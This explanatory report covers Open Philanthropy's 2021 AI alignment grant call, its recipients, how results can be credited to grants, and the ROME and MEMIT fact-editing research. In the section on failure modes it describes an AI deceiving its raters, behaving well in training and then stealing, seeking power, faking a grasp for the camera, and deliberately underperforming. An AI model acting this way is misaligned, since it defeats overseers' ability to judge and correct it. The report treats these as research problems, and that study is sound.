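# What the 2021–2022 calls for academic research on language-model safety produced

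## What did the 2021 call for proposals ask researchers to do?

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, invited researchers to propose projects on AI alignment. Its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* defines alignment as the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers and still robustly try to do what those designers intended. Because the definition concerns what a system tries to do, a system that tries to do the right thing and fails is unskilled rather than misaligned. A misaligned system may be very skilled but use that skill to do something its designers never wanted.

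In a request for proposals, a funder publicly describes the work it wants, sets the terms and invites applications. Open Philanthropy usually found grants by searching and networking instead, according to Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, and they hoped that open calls would turn up opportunities this method missed. When Open Philanthropy asked for comments on a draft in August 2021, the organisers told one commenter that the call was an experiment and that they did not yet know whether they would run more. Open Philanthropy later ran another, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which took applications until 15 April 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, reports in its grant notice *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* that the 2021 call led to $16,604,737 in funding, mostly for university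 professors.

### Language models and human feedback

The call covered deep learning systems, which are built from large neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the network's outputs fit the training data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and people can use it to answer questions and follow instructions.

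A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the same opening words about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only learned to predict text, names George W. Bush but then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

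In that further training, called fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model again on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. The simplest kind trains the model to predict good answers piece by piece. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers instead, and Lambert breaks it into three steps. First, the developer starts with a model that can already answer a user's questions. Second, people compare its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as those people would. Third, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well.

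RLHF's weak point is that the reward model's score only approximates what people want, so a language model trained hard enough to maximize that score can learn to produce answers that score well but aren't good. In 2021 RLHF was still mostly a research technique. ChatGPT, which made it famous, came out in November 2022, ten months after the call closed.

### Four ways for the feedback to fail

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, who ran the call, began by explaining why they were worried, and warned that their views might not represent those of Open Philanthropy as a whole. They thought it plausible that later this century AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. Such systems might acquire objectives that nobody wanted and seek power to pursue them, until people had lost most of their influence over the future. Trustworthy systems might also cost more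 to build, which would give companies and armies a reason to deploy untrustworthy ones. Beckstead and Bergal therefore wanted research that would make trustworthy systems easier to build.

An obvious approach is to have people rate what a system does and train it on the ratings. Open Philanthropy listed four ways this could go wrong. In an example from Cotra's *Techniques for enhancing human feedback* that can illustrate all four, a company trains a powerful model to run a business, and the easiest route to high profits involves stealing.

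- Inadequate human feedback. Raters mark down blatant theft, but they can't follow a tangle of financial contracts that amounts to theft, so the model gets good marks for it. Raters who instead punish everything they don't understand end up with a much less useful model, and a competitor who trains on profit alone may beat it.
- Deceiving human evaluators. The model has picked up an objective of its own and understands how its raters work. It deliberately arranges the contracts to look sound.
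- Competent misgeneralization. The ratings are good and the model behaves well throughout training. Then it meets a market unlike any it has trained on, keeps all its commercial skill and pursues the wrong goal with it.
- Deceptive misgeneralization. The model has the wrong goal from early on but behaves impeccably while in training, because that is how it gets deployed. The stealing starts afterwards.

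In its August draft, Open Philanthropy treated deceiving evaluators as a special case of inadequate feedback, and deceptive misgeneralization as a special case of competent misgeneralization. The published text lists all four at the same level, but the draft's arrangement makes the logic clearer. There are two basic problems, bad ratings and bad behaviour in new conditions, and each gets worse if the system is working against the people who train it.

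The evidence for the four was uneven in 2021. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) clearly demonstrated competent misgeneralization in an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before, so it had apparently learned to move right. More varied training levels made the failure less likely.

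Researchers had also seen something like a system deceiving its evaluators. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained to grasp an object using human judgements of how it did. It learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The robot didn't need to understand its judges to do this, because training had rewarded what looked right on camera. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Beckstead and Bergal's concern, which was about a system with a sophisticated model of the people rating it.

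For deceptive misgeneralization they relied mainly on an argument quoted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A friendly system and an unfriendly one would both behave well in a test environment if good behaviour gets them released, so good behaviour in the test is weak evidence that a system is friendly.

### The four research directions

Each proposal had to fit one of four research directions. A different researcher wrote the detailed brief for each direction. Bergal posted the briefs alongside the main call under the heading *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, starting on 28 October 2021.

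Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote "Measuring and forecasting risks", which called for quantitative work on all four failures. Steinhardt counted any reproducible quantity as a measurement, but excluded single anecdotes, thought experiments and theorems. Among other things, Steinhardt hoped researchers would learn how supervision has to scale as models get stronger. Hurried crowdworkers may miss bad outputs that a careful rater would catch, so an experimenter can vary the care of the raters and the strength of the model and record which bad outputs the raters miss. Nobody had measured whether a slightly more attentive supervisor could steer a much stronger model or whether the returns to more attentive supervision were far worse than that.

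Steinhardt also wanted warning of emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Size alone is a poor guide to them. In figures Steinhardt took from the research behind OpenAI's language model GPT-3, a fourfold increase in size raised a translation score from 5 to 25, while a 1,750-fold increase raised accuracy on a physical-reasoning test only from 65% to 85%. Steinhardt hoped researchers would find precursors, signs in one model that would let them predict what the next could do. Smaller targets included a benchmark for models that perform worse than they can, such as a coding assistant that writes correct code when the prompt looks professional but buggy code when it looks like a beginner's. Steinhardt promised that a well-run project that looked for deception and found none would count as a success.

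Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the brief on enhancing human feedback, which directly addressed the problem of inadequate ratings. Researchers now call this area scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people judge AI work they could not do or check unaided. Cotra asked how raters who know no economics could train a model to explain economics accurately, or how raters could train a model to translate a language they don't speak. She suggested using helper models that point out flaws in another model's answer, and finding ways to split a hard judgement into smaller questions. More unusually, she suggested training a model on ratings that people had made after a minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether its behaviour also satisfied people who had thought for five hours.

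Two results would have satisfied Cotra's brief most directly. One was a demonstration that non-experts could effectively evaluate a model on expert matters such as legal or medical advice. The other was a systematic comparison of how performance under different techniques improves with the amount of human labour put into feedback. Both are harder to achieve than a model that people simply prefer.

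Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the brief that Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021). It covers mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Engineers catch many faults in ordinary software by reading the code, including faults they would never have thought to test for, and Olah wanted the same to be possible for neural networks. This direction therefore addressed misgeneralization most directly, since in that problem good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Olah's stated aspiration was to explain any one modern network fully. The closest anyone had come was explaining about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For language models, Olah posed more specific questions, including how a model stores facts and what controls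 whether it produces true or false statements.

Owain Evans, then at the University of Oxford, wrote the brief on truthful and honest AI. He calls a system truthful to the degree that it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it holds that belief but says the Earth is round to do well on science quizzes, it is truthful on that point but not honest. Neither property requires much knowledge, since a truthful system may give vague answers or refuse to answer.

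Honesty is the harder of the two to test, because it is unclear what it means for a language model to believe anything. Evans gave the example of a model that can accurately predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to some question and a layperson would answer "no". It is hard to say whether that model knows the answer is yes.

Honesty could help with alignment by improving human feedback, since an honest model could tell raters the consequences of a model's action when they can't work them out themselves. Evans hoped for benchmarks that covered a wide range of difficulty, so that they would stay useful as models grew, and for training methods that made models more truthful without hurting their performance on other tasks. One suggested method was to fine-tune a model to state calibrated confidence, so that claims it makes with "40% confidence" are correct about 40% of the time. Evans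 described safety-motivated research on truthfulness as a new area and told applicants not to treat the suggestions as fixed.

### Terms, timetable and models

Anyone could apply, with or without a university or company affiliation. The terms became more generous between the August draft and the published call, and the proposals got shorter.

| | August 2021 draft | Published call |
|---|---|---|
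| Normal maximum | $750,000 over up to two years | $1 million over up to two years |
| Deadline | 1 December 2021 | 10 January 2022, then 17 January |
| Project description | Up to 10 pages | 2 to 5 pages |
| Stage 1 results | Early February 2022 | Late February 2022 |
| Final decisions | Early March 2022 | Late March 2022 |

Applicants had to describe the steps of their project and the outcome they hoped for. They also had to explain how that outcome would help avoid the feedback or misgeneralization failures, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI systems would cause humanity to lose its influence over the future. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to devote most of the description to the steps and the outcome, but said it would examine the explanation of impact critically. Applicants who passed the first stage might face follow-up questions or an interview.

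Each grant paid for one project and could not be renewed, although the funder might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer grants. Grantees had to send the funder a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end of the grant, which could last two years.

The draft application form also capped indirect costs, the share of a grant that a university takes for overheads, at 10% of direct costs. It encouraged applicants to ask for more computing than academic grants usually cover.

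Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to two language models that anyone could download, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, and to OpenAI's paid service for fine-tuning its larger models. Open Philanthropy offered to cover the fees. On 14 December 2021, about five weeks before the final deadline, OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) announced that developers could fine-tune GPT-3 with a single command.

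Customers of the service could train a custom version of a large model but could not see its parameters. Anyone who wanted to study a model's internal workings, as Olah's direction required, therefore had to use the smaller public models. The service also depended on OpenAI's plans. In a note of 8 May 2026 on *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform, which it had already closed to new users.

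## Who was funded, and how can a result be credited to the money?

Some time after choosing the recipients, Open Philanthropy added a link on the call's page to a "list of successful proposals". The list gives each recipient's name, institution and research direction, but no project titles, individual amounts or start dates, so an outsider has to work out from later papers what each recipient had promised to do. The latest version, for which Good Ventures last changed the total in May 2025, has 24 names.

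| Direction | Recipients | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | David Bau (Northeastern), Yonatan Belinkov (Technion), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) | 6 | 25% |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Michael Wellman (Michigan), David McAllester (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago) | 2 | 8% |
| Enhancing human feedback | Yoav Artzi (Cornell), Samuel Bowman (New York University), Greg Durrett (Texas at Austin), Faramarz Fekri (Georgia Tech), Mohit Iyyer (Massachusetts, Amherst), Daniel Kang (Illinois), Victor Veitch (Chicago) | 7 | 29% |
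| Truthful and honest AI | David Blei (Columbia), Peter Clark (Allen Institute for AI), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford), He He (New York University), Dan Klein (Berkeley), David Krueger (Cambridge), Colin Raffel (North Carolina, Chapel Hill) | 8 | 33% |
| Other | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) | 1 | 4% |

Twenty of the 24 recipients worked in the United States, two in Canada, and one each in Britain and Israel. Clark, who works for a nonprofit research institute, is the only one outside a university or graduate institute. The total of $16,604,737 averages about $692,000 per recipient, a little over two-thirds of the normal maximum of $1 million. The amount each person received is not public.

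Only two recipients, McAllester and Wellman, had grants to measure risks, although Steinhardt's brief had asked for quantitative work on all four failures that worried the funder. Even if each received the normal maximum, their combined share would be about 12% of the money. Without application numbers, nobody outside the funder can tell whether few people applied under this heading or many did and the proposals were poor. The headings also show only how Open Philanthropy classified each project, and a professor with a grant for human feedback could easily end up measuring a risk.

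### Three versions of the list

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published the grant notice on their websites, and the total and the names in it have since changed. The earliest stored copy has a 2022 copyright date. Open Philanthropy revised the total in March 2024, and a further revision followed in May 2025.

| | Earliest copy | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $14,459,002 | $15,700,072 | $16,604,737 |
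| Names | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Average per name | about $602,000 | about $683,000 | about $692,000 |
| New names | | Ganguli, Kang, Krueger | Belinkov |
| Missing names | | Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia, James Payor | |

Twenty people are on every version of the list, and 28 are on at least one. The four who disappeared from later versions are the only people ever listed without an institution. In the earliest copy, MacDiarmid and Wang are in the interpretability group, Recchia is under human feedback, and Payor is with Finn in the last group.

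These four people did not necessarily lose their grants, since the total rose by $1,241,070 in the same revision that removed their names. Open Philanthropy may have moved grants to individuals into separate records or removed the names for privacy, or the four may never have taken the money. The earliest list gave institutions in parentheses "if applicable". Open Philanthropy dropped those two words in March 2024, which might suggest that it had decided to list only people with an institution. But the 2025 version includes the words again and still omits the four people, so the change in wording is weak evidence.

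The additions are nearly as hard to interpret. The total rose by $904,665 when Belinkov's name appeared. This could be a single grant to Belinkov, since it is below the $1 million maximum, or a smaller grant to Belinkov plus extra money for others. The name's appearance does not show when Belinkov's funding began, because Belinkov had already thanked Open Philanthropy for an alignment grant in a paper dated 2022. Good Ventures still gives April 2022 as the award date for the whole sum, including any money it added later.

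These changes affect any conclusion about universities. On the earliest list, 19 of 24 recipients (79%) worked at a university or graduate institute, compared with 23 of 24 (96%) on the latest. Someone who saw only the latest list would think that a call open to everybody had funded almost nobody outside academia. It is safest to treat all 28 as recipients. If they all shared the latest total, the average falls to about $593,000.

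### What counts as a result

A great deal of what the recipients published after April 2022 had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy's grants, because professors run groups of students with many projects and several sources of money. Four terms help distinguish the different claims about what the grants produced.

- A credited output is a paper, tool or dataset whose makers thank Open Philanthropy for support in the acknowledgements.
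- An output of a funded group is work that a recipient's group did during the grant period without thanking Open Philanthropy. For the original recipients that period runs from April 2022 to about the spring of 2024, though papers often come out a year or more after the work. For people who joined the list later, the period is unknown.
- A result is durable if people outside the group that made it still used it, maintained it or built on it in 2025 or 2026.
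- A result is overtaken if a later method, tool or dataset has replaced it in practice. The replacement usually came from a company laboratory.

The last two can both be true of the same project. Researchers may keep using a dataset for years after abandoning the method it was built to test. Being overtaken isn't necessarily a failure, since the people who built the replacement may have learned from the original.

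Whether the grant made a difference depends on additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or not as soon, without the money. None of the four terms establishes this. A paper can be a durable, credited output and still have almost no additionality.

### Why an acknowledgement is weak evidence

Acknowledgements are the best public link between a grant and a paper, but they can credit a grant for a paper that would have been written without it, or omit a grant that made a paper possible. One reason is that money is fungible, meaning that one source can replace another. Suppose a professor has two projects worth doing and a government grant that covers one student, who would work on the first project. Then Open Philanthropy funds the first project, so the government money goes to the second. The professor thanks Open Philanthropy in the first paper, which would have been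 written anyway, and thanks the government in the second, which exists only because of Open Philanthropy's grant.

Selection makes it even harder to credit results to the money. A funder that picks strong groups will see strong papers afterwards even if its money changed nothing, because those groups were already producing them. But a grant may also draw a student into alignment research who publishes important work two years later with someone else's funding, and the acknowledgements in that work would not mention the original grant.

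Open Philanthropy had tried to credit results to a grant before. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a call for research on safe and beneficial AI, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the funding. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or taken part in. To work out what its own contribution had achieved, Open Philanthropy asked in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) which projects would have gone unfunded without it. About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, and the institute might have saved some of those by trimming other grants. Judging from their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than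 expected.

Open Philanthropy ran the 2021 call itself, so no other funder would have paid for most of the same projects. But the recipients could still apply to government agencies, companies and their own universities for money. A grant also can't be credited with a project that its researchers were going to do with money they already had.

In the same evaluation, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they had become more worried about proposals that are nominally about AI safety but continue work the researchers "would have carried out anyway". This is an obvious risk in a call that went mostly to established professors with their own research programmes. The promised scrutiny of each applicant's explanation of impact may have screened out the proposals with the weakest connections to safety, but a professor already doing relevant work could explain its relevance honestly and still not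 need the grant.

Whether a result depended on the grant is therefore a matter of judgement, though some public facts help. It is more plausible that it did when the work began after April 2022, when the recipient had not worked on the subject before, and when the authors thank only Open Philanthropy for funding. It is also more plausible when the project answers an unusual question from one of the briefs than when any group in the field might have tried it.

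### One paper, from acknowledgement to verdict

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), a well-known interpretability paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues, is a good test case. It is about where a language model stores facts, one of the questions in Olah's brief.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for three of its four authors, Kevin Meng, David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, through "an AI Alignment grant". The paper is therefore a credited output, but the grant may not have come from the 2021 call, because Open Philanthropy also gave Northeastern University a separate $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting large language models. The earliest stored copy of the list already includes that second grant. The 2021 call is still the likelier source, since Open Philanthropy described the call as funding for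 AI alignment projects.

The grant can't have paid for the findings in the first version of the paper, which Meng and colleagues posted in February 2022. Applications had closed only the month before, and the award date is April. Meng and colleagues later revised the text, and the revised version cites their follow-up work on editing many facts at once, so the grant may well have paid for some of the revision.

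In 2020, Bau and other co-authors published a way to insert a new association into one layer of an image-generating network. The 2022 paper adapts that idea to language models. Bau was therefore already working on this kind of editing before Open Philanthropy announced the call in October 2021.

Meng and Bau also thank the US defence research agency DARPA for two contracts, which date from 2018 and 2020, according to their numbers. Belinkov thanks the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation, and also had a fellowship at the Technion. The authors give their strongest thanks to Antonio Torralba, Martin Wattenberg and Bill Ferguson, whose discussions, encouragement and financial support, they write, "enabled this project".

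The paper acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy, probably through the 2021 call, but the grant added little or nothing to its original findings. A tally of papers with such acknowledgments would still have counted it as a full success. A better argument for the grant is that it let the same researchers continue and expand their work, which depends on what they published next.

### What the funder has published

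Open Philanthropy should have far better evidence than this in its grantees' six-monthly and final reports. If each of the 24 people on the latest list ran one two-year project, there would be 72 to 96 progress reports and 24 final ones. Berger (2025) reports in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the funder's staff also predict the main outcomes of grants they approve and track those predictions. Neither the reports nor any predictions about these grants seem to be public, and there is no published evaluation of the call or figure for how many people applied.

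Not knowing the number of applicants makes the call harder to evaluate. Knowing who applied, and which recipients Open Philanthropy already had in mind, would help show whether the call turned up new opportunities, as Karnofsky and Berger had hoped. Knowing which applicants narrowly missed out would be even more useful, because their later work would give some idea of what similar researchers did without the money.

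Open Philanthropy has disclosed more about other programmes. It reported that it had chosen four doctoral students from 397 applicants for the 2021 class of its AI fellowship. When it closed a later call, for benchmarks that test AI agents built from language models, it announced that it had made $25 million in grants and pointed readers to examples. The 2017 evaluation disclosed much more than either, but the staff mostly avoided naming individual projects so as not to damage their reputations unfairly. Outsiders might learn a lot about the 2021 call as a whole from a similar evaluation, but still be unsure about any one grant.

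The annual reviews add little. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger listed the alignment projects among the year's highlights in AI and among the open calls that had led to funding. Berger also called another open programme, the $150 million Regranting Challenge, a success because all the money had gone to programmes that met the funder's standard and the applications had been stronger and more varied than expected. Berger made no such claim for the alignment call, whose first grants were then about a year old.

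By the next review, in March 2024, two-year grants from the first round were close to finishing. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) acknowledged several mistakes, including the funder's slowness to act on lead poisoning and a grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an events venue in Oxford, but did not mention the alignment call. The published summary of Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) does not mention it either.

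The closest thing to a verdict is a remark by Berger in the 2024 review. Berger said the two main reasons the funder had not expanded its technical safety grants sooner were the difficulty of hiring senior staff and "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". That spending included the 2021 call, so the remark presumably covers it. But Open Philanthropy had supported work on AI safety since 2015, and Berger did not say which programmes had disappointed, so the disappointment could have come mainly from other grants.

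Berger also thought that Open Philanthropy had drawn the wrong lesson from it and had adjusted too slowly as AI progress changed what technical research could achieve. In Berger's view, researchers could now test specific predictions about dangerous behaviour on models capable enough to show it. If so, some of the earlier grants may have disappointed because they came too soon. This is plausible for a call that pointed applicants to GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, but it is hard to tell bad timing from bad projects without the grantees' reports.

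The funder's later spending suggests that it had not given up on the approach. Berger planned to spend at least $40 million through the funder's 2025 call for safety research. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reported commitments of $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. One 2026 grant, of $160 million to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is nearly ten times the total paid out under the 2021 call.

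## Did the grants show how language models store facts?

The grants only partly showed how language models store facts. According to the brief that Bergal and Beckstead published, the purpose of Olah's question was to get at a model's knowledge directly, without relying on the model to be truthful. David Bau's group at Northeastern University was already working on the question when Open Philanthropy made its awards. The group had found a stage of processing that matters when a model recalls a fact, and with its grant it learned to rewrite thousands of facts in a model at once, but neither result lets anyone read out what a model knows.

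### Causal tracing

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The layer updates these states using attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's state separately. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 280 hidden states, any of which might carry the fact that completes the sentence.

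Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find which parts of a language model store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the steps with an example.

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save every hidden state. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.1%.
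3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the saved hidden state. Let the remaining layers run normally and see how far the probability recovers.
4. Do this for every token and layer, and map the recoveries.

Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together (ten in this example) when they test MLPs alone, so the map is less precise than the description suggests.

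Across 1,000 factual statements, restoring a state in GPT-2 XL worked best just before the answer and at the last token of the subject's name, well before the end of the sentence. The first result is unsurprising because the model must have computed its answer by then. When Meng and colleagues disabled the MLPs at the subject's last token, restoring a state in the lowest layers did much less, but restoring one in higher layers still worked. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies this to the end of the sentence.

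### Rewriting one fact

If the middle MLPs store facts, we should be able to change a fact by changing an MLP. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method in the same paper, treats one weight matrix W inside an MLP as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is a vector that identifies a subject, and the value v = Wk is a vector that encodes the stored information about that subject.

Suppose the aim is to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. To get the key, ROME runs the model on a few short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the MLP's internal activity at the last token. To get the new value, it searches for an output vector that would make the model complete "Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalizes any vector that changes how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower. ROME then replaces W with

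W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v is the new value, and C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. W′k equals v because the added term supplies the difference v − Wk. Any other key gets the same correction only to the extent that it overlaps with k, with C reducing the weight of directions that many keys share. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

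After this edit, GPT-J generated text that placed the Eiffel Tower across from the Vatican and directed a traveller in Berlin to take the train to Rome. The edit had specified neither statement, so it had done more than make the model repeat a sentence.

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. It tests whether the edited model rates the false answer as more likely than the true one, whether it still does when the prompt is rephrased, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same (it should still place the Louvre in Paris). They tried 7,500 of these edits on GPT-2 XL.

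| Method | Prefers new answer | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The other methods either failed to generalize or changed too much. ROME avoided both problems, although the test is fairly lenient because it only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old one. Fifteen volunteers compared generated texts and were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's texts consistent with the inserted fact than texts from limited fine-tuning, but they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

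ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a second edit. A person who learned that the Space Needle had moved would change both answers. This suggests that ROME changes only what the model associates with a name, not a belief about the world.

### Rewriting thousands

The grant's contribution is easier to see in the follow-up paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) posted in October. They credit "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy" with supporting the whole project, and the only other funders they name supported Yonatan Belinkov. Open Philanthropy dates its next grant to Bau to November 2022, a month after the paper appeared, so the money very probably came from the 2021 call. The group would probably have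 tried to scale up ROME without the grant, because it was the obvious next step, but perhaps not as quickly.

The new method, MEMIT, differs from ROME in two ways. ROME forces one key to produce one value exactly. MEMIT puts the keys and values of all the new facts into two matrices, K and M, and looks for the change Δ that fits the old and new memories together with the least squared error:

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

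In this formula, C represents the old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J). It starts with the lowest layer, has each layer contribute an equal share, and recalculates before moving up.

Earlier evaluations had tried at most 75 edits. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J, which then preferred the new answer 98.9% of the time, or 88.6% when they rephrased the prompt. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied to the same facts one after another, scored about 50% on all three measures, the same as choosing between the two answers at random. It worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 99.4% on the new answers but left the model unable to write normal text. MEMIT did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX,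 which has 20 billion parameters, as on GPT-J, which has 6 billion.

### Does finding a fact help to change it?

The argument so far is that tracing shows where a model stores a fact, and that editing works because it changes that place. Meng and colleagues checked this in the ROME paper and found that, on average, edits to GPT-2 XL generalized best around layer 18, within the range that tracing had highlighted.

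Hase and colleagues, who worked at Google Research and the University of North Carolina, tested whether tracing a fact to a layer predicts how well editing that layer will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce, traced each one and then tried to overwrite it at different layers. Many of the facts appeared to sit outside the layers that MEMIT edits, but this made no difference to whether the edits succeeded. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the strength of the tracing effect had a slightly negative correlation with edit success (−0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

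These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects, and when they used MEMIT or fine-tuning. In tasks that seem closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the model had to produce the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a situation that tracing itself creates and that has little practical use.

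Their explanation is that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a sentence. But information builds up over many layers, and an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The February 2022 version of the ROME paper had similarly proposed that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If that's right, it explains why editing works in so many layers, but also means a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact before.

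This matters beyond ROME because many interpretability researchers had tested their explanations the same way, by changing the part of a model they thought was responsible for a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changed. If auditors ever inspect models as Olah hoped, they could miss where a model stores information by looking only where an edit has worked.

Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them, and the disagreement seems to have been friendly.

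### What editing does to a model, and who still uses it

A more practical objection is that the damage from edits accumulates. MEMIT's 10,000 facts went in as one batch, but anyone keeping a model up to date would edit it repeatedly as facts changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT on GPT-J one fact at a time, using a sample of 2,000 CounterFact statements. The model's accuracy on similar subjects declined steadily, as it had with ROME, and it began to lose earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with ROME. With both methods, the gradual losses were eventually followed by a sudden collapse. Other researchers have since studied the damage under controlled conditions. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for instance, uses synthetic data.

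Researchers were still using both methods in 2025 and 2026. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies a newer kind of editing to commonsense knowledge in small models and describes MEMIT as one of its predecessors. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) treats ROME as something to defend against. ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal which layer someone has edited. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements. It compares several methods, including ROME, on GPT-2 XL and tries only ROME on the larger Llama 2 7B.

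*CounterMoral* also suggests how the argument about localization turned out in practice. It used the default layer in a standard editing package and skipped causal tracing, a reasonable shortcut given what Hase and colleagues found.

Researchers therefore still use ROME and MEMIT and compare newer methods against them, often on models from 2019 to 2023. None of these projects involves a company correcting a model that the public uses, and the forgetting results are a good reason to be wary of doing so.

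### Function vectors

Olah had also asked in the brief what happens inside a model when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow" without being told that the task is to find opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the model that represents the task.

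They adapted the logic of causal tracing. They gave the model prompts in which the examples had the wrong answers, so that it couldn't work out the task. Then they replaced the output of one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, with its average output on good prompts, and measured how much this helped. In GPT-J they picked the 10 most helpful of 448 heads and added up their average outputs to get what they call a function vector. Adding this vector to a hidden state about a third of the way through the model, with no examples in the prompt, raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

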